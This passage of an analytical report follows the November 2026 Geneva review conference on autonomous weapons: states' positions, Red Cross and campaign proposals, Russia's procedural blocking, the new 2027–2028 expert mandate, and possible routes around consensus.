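The United States argued for more expert work before states settled the form of an instrument. It suggested a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about military practice. Its case is most persuasive on software, because a treaty that did not specify when an updated weapon needs a new legal review would miss many of the weapons it was meant to cover. The drawback is delay, since armed forces would go on developing and using the weapons in the meantime. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Washington wanted any negotiations to last five years.

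Several governments took positions between these two and the supporters of a treaty. India wanted the experts to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. China welcomed the experts' report without saying whether it wanted a treaty. France said it could accept negotiations but would work for any mandate that achieved consensus.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Austria made the best legal argument for one. It said that without a common rule, each state would interpret the law differently, which could undermine the law itself. The Turkish statement supports this point because it shows that governments had agreed on the same paragraphs while disagreeing about whether they imposed any obligations.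 Austria added that another round of talks without a clear aim would not resolve what the experts had failed to settle.

In a working paper for the experts' last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended stricter rules than the experts had agreed. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the targets of all others to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a petrol station becomes a lawful target only if an army uses it in a way that contributes to the fighting, which a sensor cannot easily establish. This limit would therefore have forbidden the kind of attack that Ukrainian investigators describe in Zaporizhzhia.

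It would have done less to prevent the older accidents. The Patriot battery that shot down an American F/A-18 was set to attack ballistic missiles, which are military by nature, and it hit the aircraft by mistake. The Red Cross also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately foresee. That ban is more relevant to such errors, but states would have to decide how many unexpected results make a weapon unpredictable.

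Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Carolyn Horn of Amnesty argued that countries should act before these weapons "become entrenched in military practice". Her argument resembles Bode and Huelss's theory that routine use can settle what is acceptable, and if the theory is right, that is a good reason to act quickly. But a deadline does not make an unwilling state agree, and the three organisations wanted the negotiations held in a forum where one such state could block the result.

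### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under Julien Thoni of Switzerland. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it by video to start work on binding rules. Russia then objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, which prevented the conference from adopting an agenda. Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

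For much of the week, governments therefore negotiated informally behind closed doors. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reproduces the news agency AFP's account of a draft then under discussion. The draft would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly write down existing humanitarian law on autonomous weapons and look for ways to implement it. States could have added further rules "where appropriate". Russia was resisting a fairly modest proposal, since this compromise did not contain the bans that the Red Cross wanted.

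The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. It gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. The instrument is to cover how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, with a binding protocol as one option, as Anews explains.

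Each mandate since 2021 had gone a little further than the one before. The first was to elaborate "possible measures", the second to formulate the elements of an instrument, and the third to elaborate the instrument itself. Thoni could therefore say that the CCW had agreed to launch work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. But the finished text may be another declaration. Governments that would not accept "negotiate" accepted "elaborate", probably because it does not commit them to a treaty.

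Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She also acknowledged that Guterres had wanted such an instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The procedural dispute also prevented the conference from fulfilling one of its main purposes, reviewing how states were carrying out the convention and its existing protocols.

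Accounts differ on how far Russia alone was to blame. An unnamed diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report by The Guardian, said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans had looked for a compromise. But the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were sheltering behind Russia. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, names the United States and Israel as opponents of the binding rules under discussion. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can let another one block it, so Russia's objections do not show how many other governments also wanted the proposals blocked.

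The number of supporters is also uncertain, since The Guardian reported that more than 100 states favoured a treaty, slightly more than the campaign itself counted. Antena 3 reported that China and Iran said they supported a protocol or would accept one, though both had abstained in New York a month earlier. It listed Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding rule, but also reported that European states supported a protocol or were open to one. France, at least, was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. LB.ua reported that Ukraine was among the states that backed a protocol or were open to one, despite its own reported test of a fully autonomous system.

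Supporters of a treaty can avoid the consensus rule. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as a possible forum for negotiations if the CCW failed to agree. Either route would make it easier to begin negotiations, as leaving the CCW did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks outside the CCW, and South Korea argued that rules need all the major powers to take part. A treaty without Russia, the United States, Israel and China could still make autonomous attacks harder to defend in public, but it would not bind several of the states most likely to carry them out.
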